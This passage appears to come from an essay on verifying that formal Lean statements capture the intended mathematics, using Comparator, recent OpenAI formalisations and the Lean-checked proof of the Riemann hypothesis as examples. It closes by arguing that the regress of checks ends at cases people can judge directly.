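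Reading can also reveal that a correct theorem is the wrong one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to Xena, 290 theorems came with code, but for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main result, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 instead.

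To find an error, the reader sometimes needs to know a clause in an official document. OpenAI also announced in October that it had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which is part of another Millennium Prize problem. The problem's description excludes "weak existence", which means showing that a sequence of approximations has some limit, unless the solver also establishes properties of that limit. Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI proved the kind of existence that the description excludes. His post is polemical, but other experts can test this objection by comparing the Lean theorem with the description.

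Experts read formal statements slowly, and some statements are very long. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions because Mathlib does not yet have the concepts the statement needs.

### What Comparator fixes in place

Once people trust a statement, Comparator can check whether a submitted proof proves it. According to the tool's documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, the trusted statement goes in a file called `Challenge`. Comparator builds and exports that file and the submitted one in a *sandbox*, which restricts what their code can change on the computer. It checks that the two statements match, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof.

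The tool's guarantee depends on several assumptions, including that `Challenge` and everything it imports are trustworthy. It also assumes that the user has not already compiled the submitted file, because hostile code in that file could have altered `Challenge` during compilation.

If `Challenge` contains the faulty Fermat statement, Comparator will reject a proof of the real theorem because the statements differ. Comparator holds proofs to the statement in `Challenge`, but it has no access to the English problem, so it cannot check whether that statement is right.

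Comparator also cannot stop a solver from filling in a blank answer by restating the question, as in the triangle problem from miniF2F. Lean therefore warns users that a person or another tool must always check such answers.

### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the AI model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof is too long for any person to check. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* gives its length as 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The files came with a four-page announcement instead of an ordinary paper, and Alpöge acknowledged that the proof uses methods he does not fully understand. Confidence in the result therefore had to come from the Lean code.

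The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds, of which only the first is validation: the statement is correct, the library compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid.

Many of the details come from *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a log by the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland that lists each check and its result. The table shows what the main checks, including two that concern the statement itself, could have caught.

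| Check | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Compile every file | A missing or broken part of the proof |
| List the axioms behind the theorem | An assumption in place of a proof |
| Compare the Mathlib files with the official copies | A definition that someone had altered |
| Match the theorem against a separate file containing the statement | A proof of a different theorem |
| Run several proof checkers | An invalid step that one checker had accepted |
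| Have experts read Mathlib's statement | A statement that is not the Riemann hypothesis |
| Derive equivalent statements from the theorem | A statement weaker than the Riemann hypothesis |

The proof passed the first five checks, and it would have passed them just as easily if Mathlib's statement had been wrong.

Those checks were still unusually thorough. The 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte, and the theorem depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda accepted the full proof in about 28 minutes, and con-leche, a newer checker, accepted it in just over three. If set theory is consistent, con-leche provably cannot accept a proof of a false statement. Joachim Breitner began the work that led to con-leche after the kernel bugs of summer 2026 (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Older versions of con-leche and another checker, con-ron, declined the file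 because they did not support one kind of definition. This incompleteness is no reason to doubt the proof.

The published accounts differ on whether Lean's official kernel had finished checking the full exported proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities listed it among the checkers that had accepted the export. A day later, according to the Russian news report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), Sutherland's own run had not finished, though someone else's may have been faster. Either way, the kernel had already accepted all 175,187 files one at a time.

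Sutherland also ran his checks with Claude Code, a coding agent built on the same family of models that helped find the proof. This could be a shared source of error, but dozens of other people compiled the library and got the same exported file.

To check the theorem against its target, the community wrote a file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a separate tool in con-leche both confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly Mathlib's statement.

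That statement requires `s.re`, the real part of `s`, to be 1/2 for every complex number `s` at which Mathlib's function `riemannZeta` is zero, with two kinds of exception. The first is any number of the form −2(n + 1), where `n` is a natural number. Because `n` starts at 0, these are −2, −4, −6 and so on, as they should be. The second is 1, where the zeta function has no value in ordinary mathematics but Lean has to assign one.

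A reader can check the usual traps in a few minutes. The fraction 1/2 is a real number here because `s.re` is real; under natural-number division it would be 0. Without the exception for −2, −4 and so on, the statement would be false. Writing `n` instead of `n + 1` would also exclude 0, but this would be harmless because the zeta function is −1/2 there.

This leaves the question of whether `riemannZeta` is the zeta function. Mathlib contains proofs that it equals the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, these two properties determine the function everywhere except at 1, a point the statement excludes. So even if the construction of `riemannZeta` is too complicated for most readers, a mistake in it could affect the hypothesis only if something much more basic,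 such as Mathlib's definition of a derivative, were also wrong.

The statement is also more than a year older than the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described it, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's argument. Their project used the same theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem about primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, which is another test of the definitions. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* says that Mathlib's maintainers have checked its statements of famous conjectures, and that an expert has to confirm the Lean version of any theorem not stated in Mathlib.

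According to Head Topics, Sutherland also checked whether the new theorem could be used to prove other statements equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Jeffrey Lagarias's version shows why this test is useful. Lagarias proved that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when, for every positive whole number n, the divisors of n add up to at most H + e^H log H, where H is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the limit is about 28.3.

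This inequality does not involve the zeta function. If Mathlib's statement were accidentally trivial, deriving the inequality from it would amount to proving the Riemann hypothesis. A derivation that uses only well-known mathematics therefore shows that the statement is strong enough, as long as the inequality is written correctly. The statement could still be stronger than intended, but that would not matter because Alpöge has proved it.

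Alpöge's library contains four other main theorems, including the corresponding result for the family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. People call this result the generalised Riemann hypothesis (GRH), but some use that name for much larger families. According to Sutherland's log, GRH here covers only Dirichlet L-functions. Comparator would not have caught a misunderstanding about this, because the name people give a theorem is not part of its statement.

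### Does every check need a check of its own?

Each of these methods compares the specification with something else that may also be wrong, such as a test fact, a program, a text or a reader's understanding. That reference therefore seems to need its own specification, which then needs another check, and so on without end.

The objection is right that no check can give certainty about an intention. A correct specification will fail a test written by someone who believes that 1900 was a leap year. But each new check is usually shorter and less doubtful than the thing it checks, contrary to what the objection requires. Alpöge's proof has 17 million lines, but its statement has only a few, so a person who could never check the proof can still read the statement and think about each symbol.

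A short statement can rest on long definitions, but good definitions are used in many places, and each use is a chance for a mistake to show. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, from more than 700 contributors. If its addition of real numbers were wrong, many familiar theorems would become impossible to prove. A new definition that appears in a single conjecture gets hardly any such testing, which is why the 5,600 lines behind the classification of finite simple groups deserve more suspicion than the few behind the Riemann hypothesis.

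People can also recognise a mistake without a full account of what would be right. Someone who has never defined sorting can see that an empty list is the wrong result of sorting 2, 1. That judgement doesn't come from a more general specification that would itself need checking, so in practice the regress ends at cases people can judge directly. If the specification allows the empty list, either the specification or the judgement is wrong, and a person can look at the example and decide which.

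Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because adding test facts, like adding checkers, may not reduce the share of missed errors below some minimum. If a quarter of wrong definitions go wrong only in cases that none of the facts cover, at least a quarter of wrong definitions will pass, however many facts the author adds about the cases already covered. To catch these errors, the author needs a different kind of fact or a reader with different knowledge.
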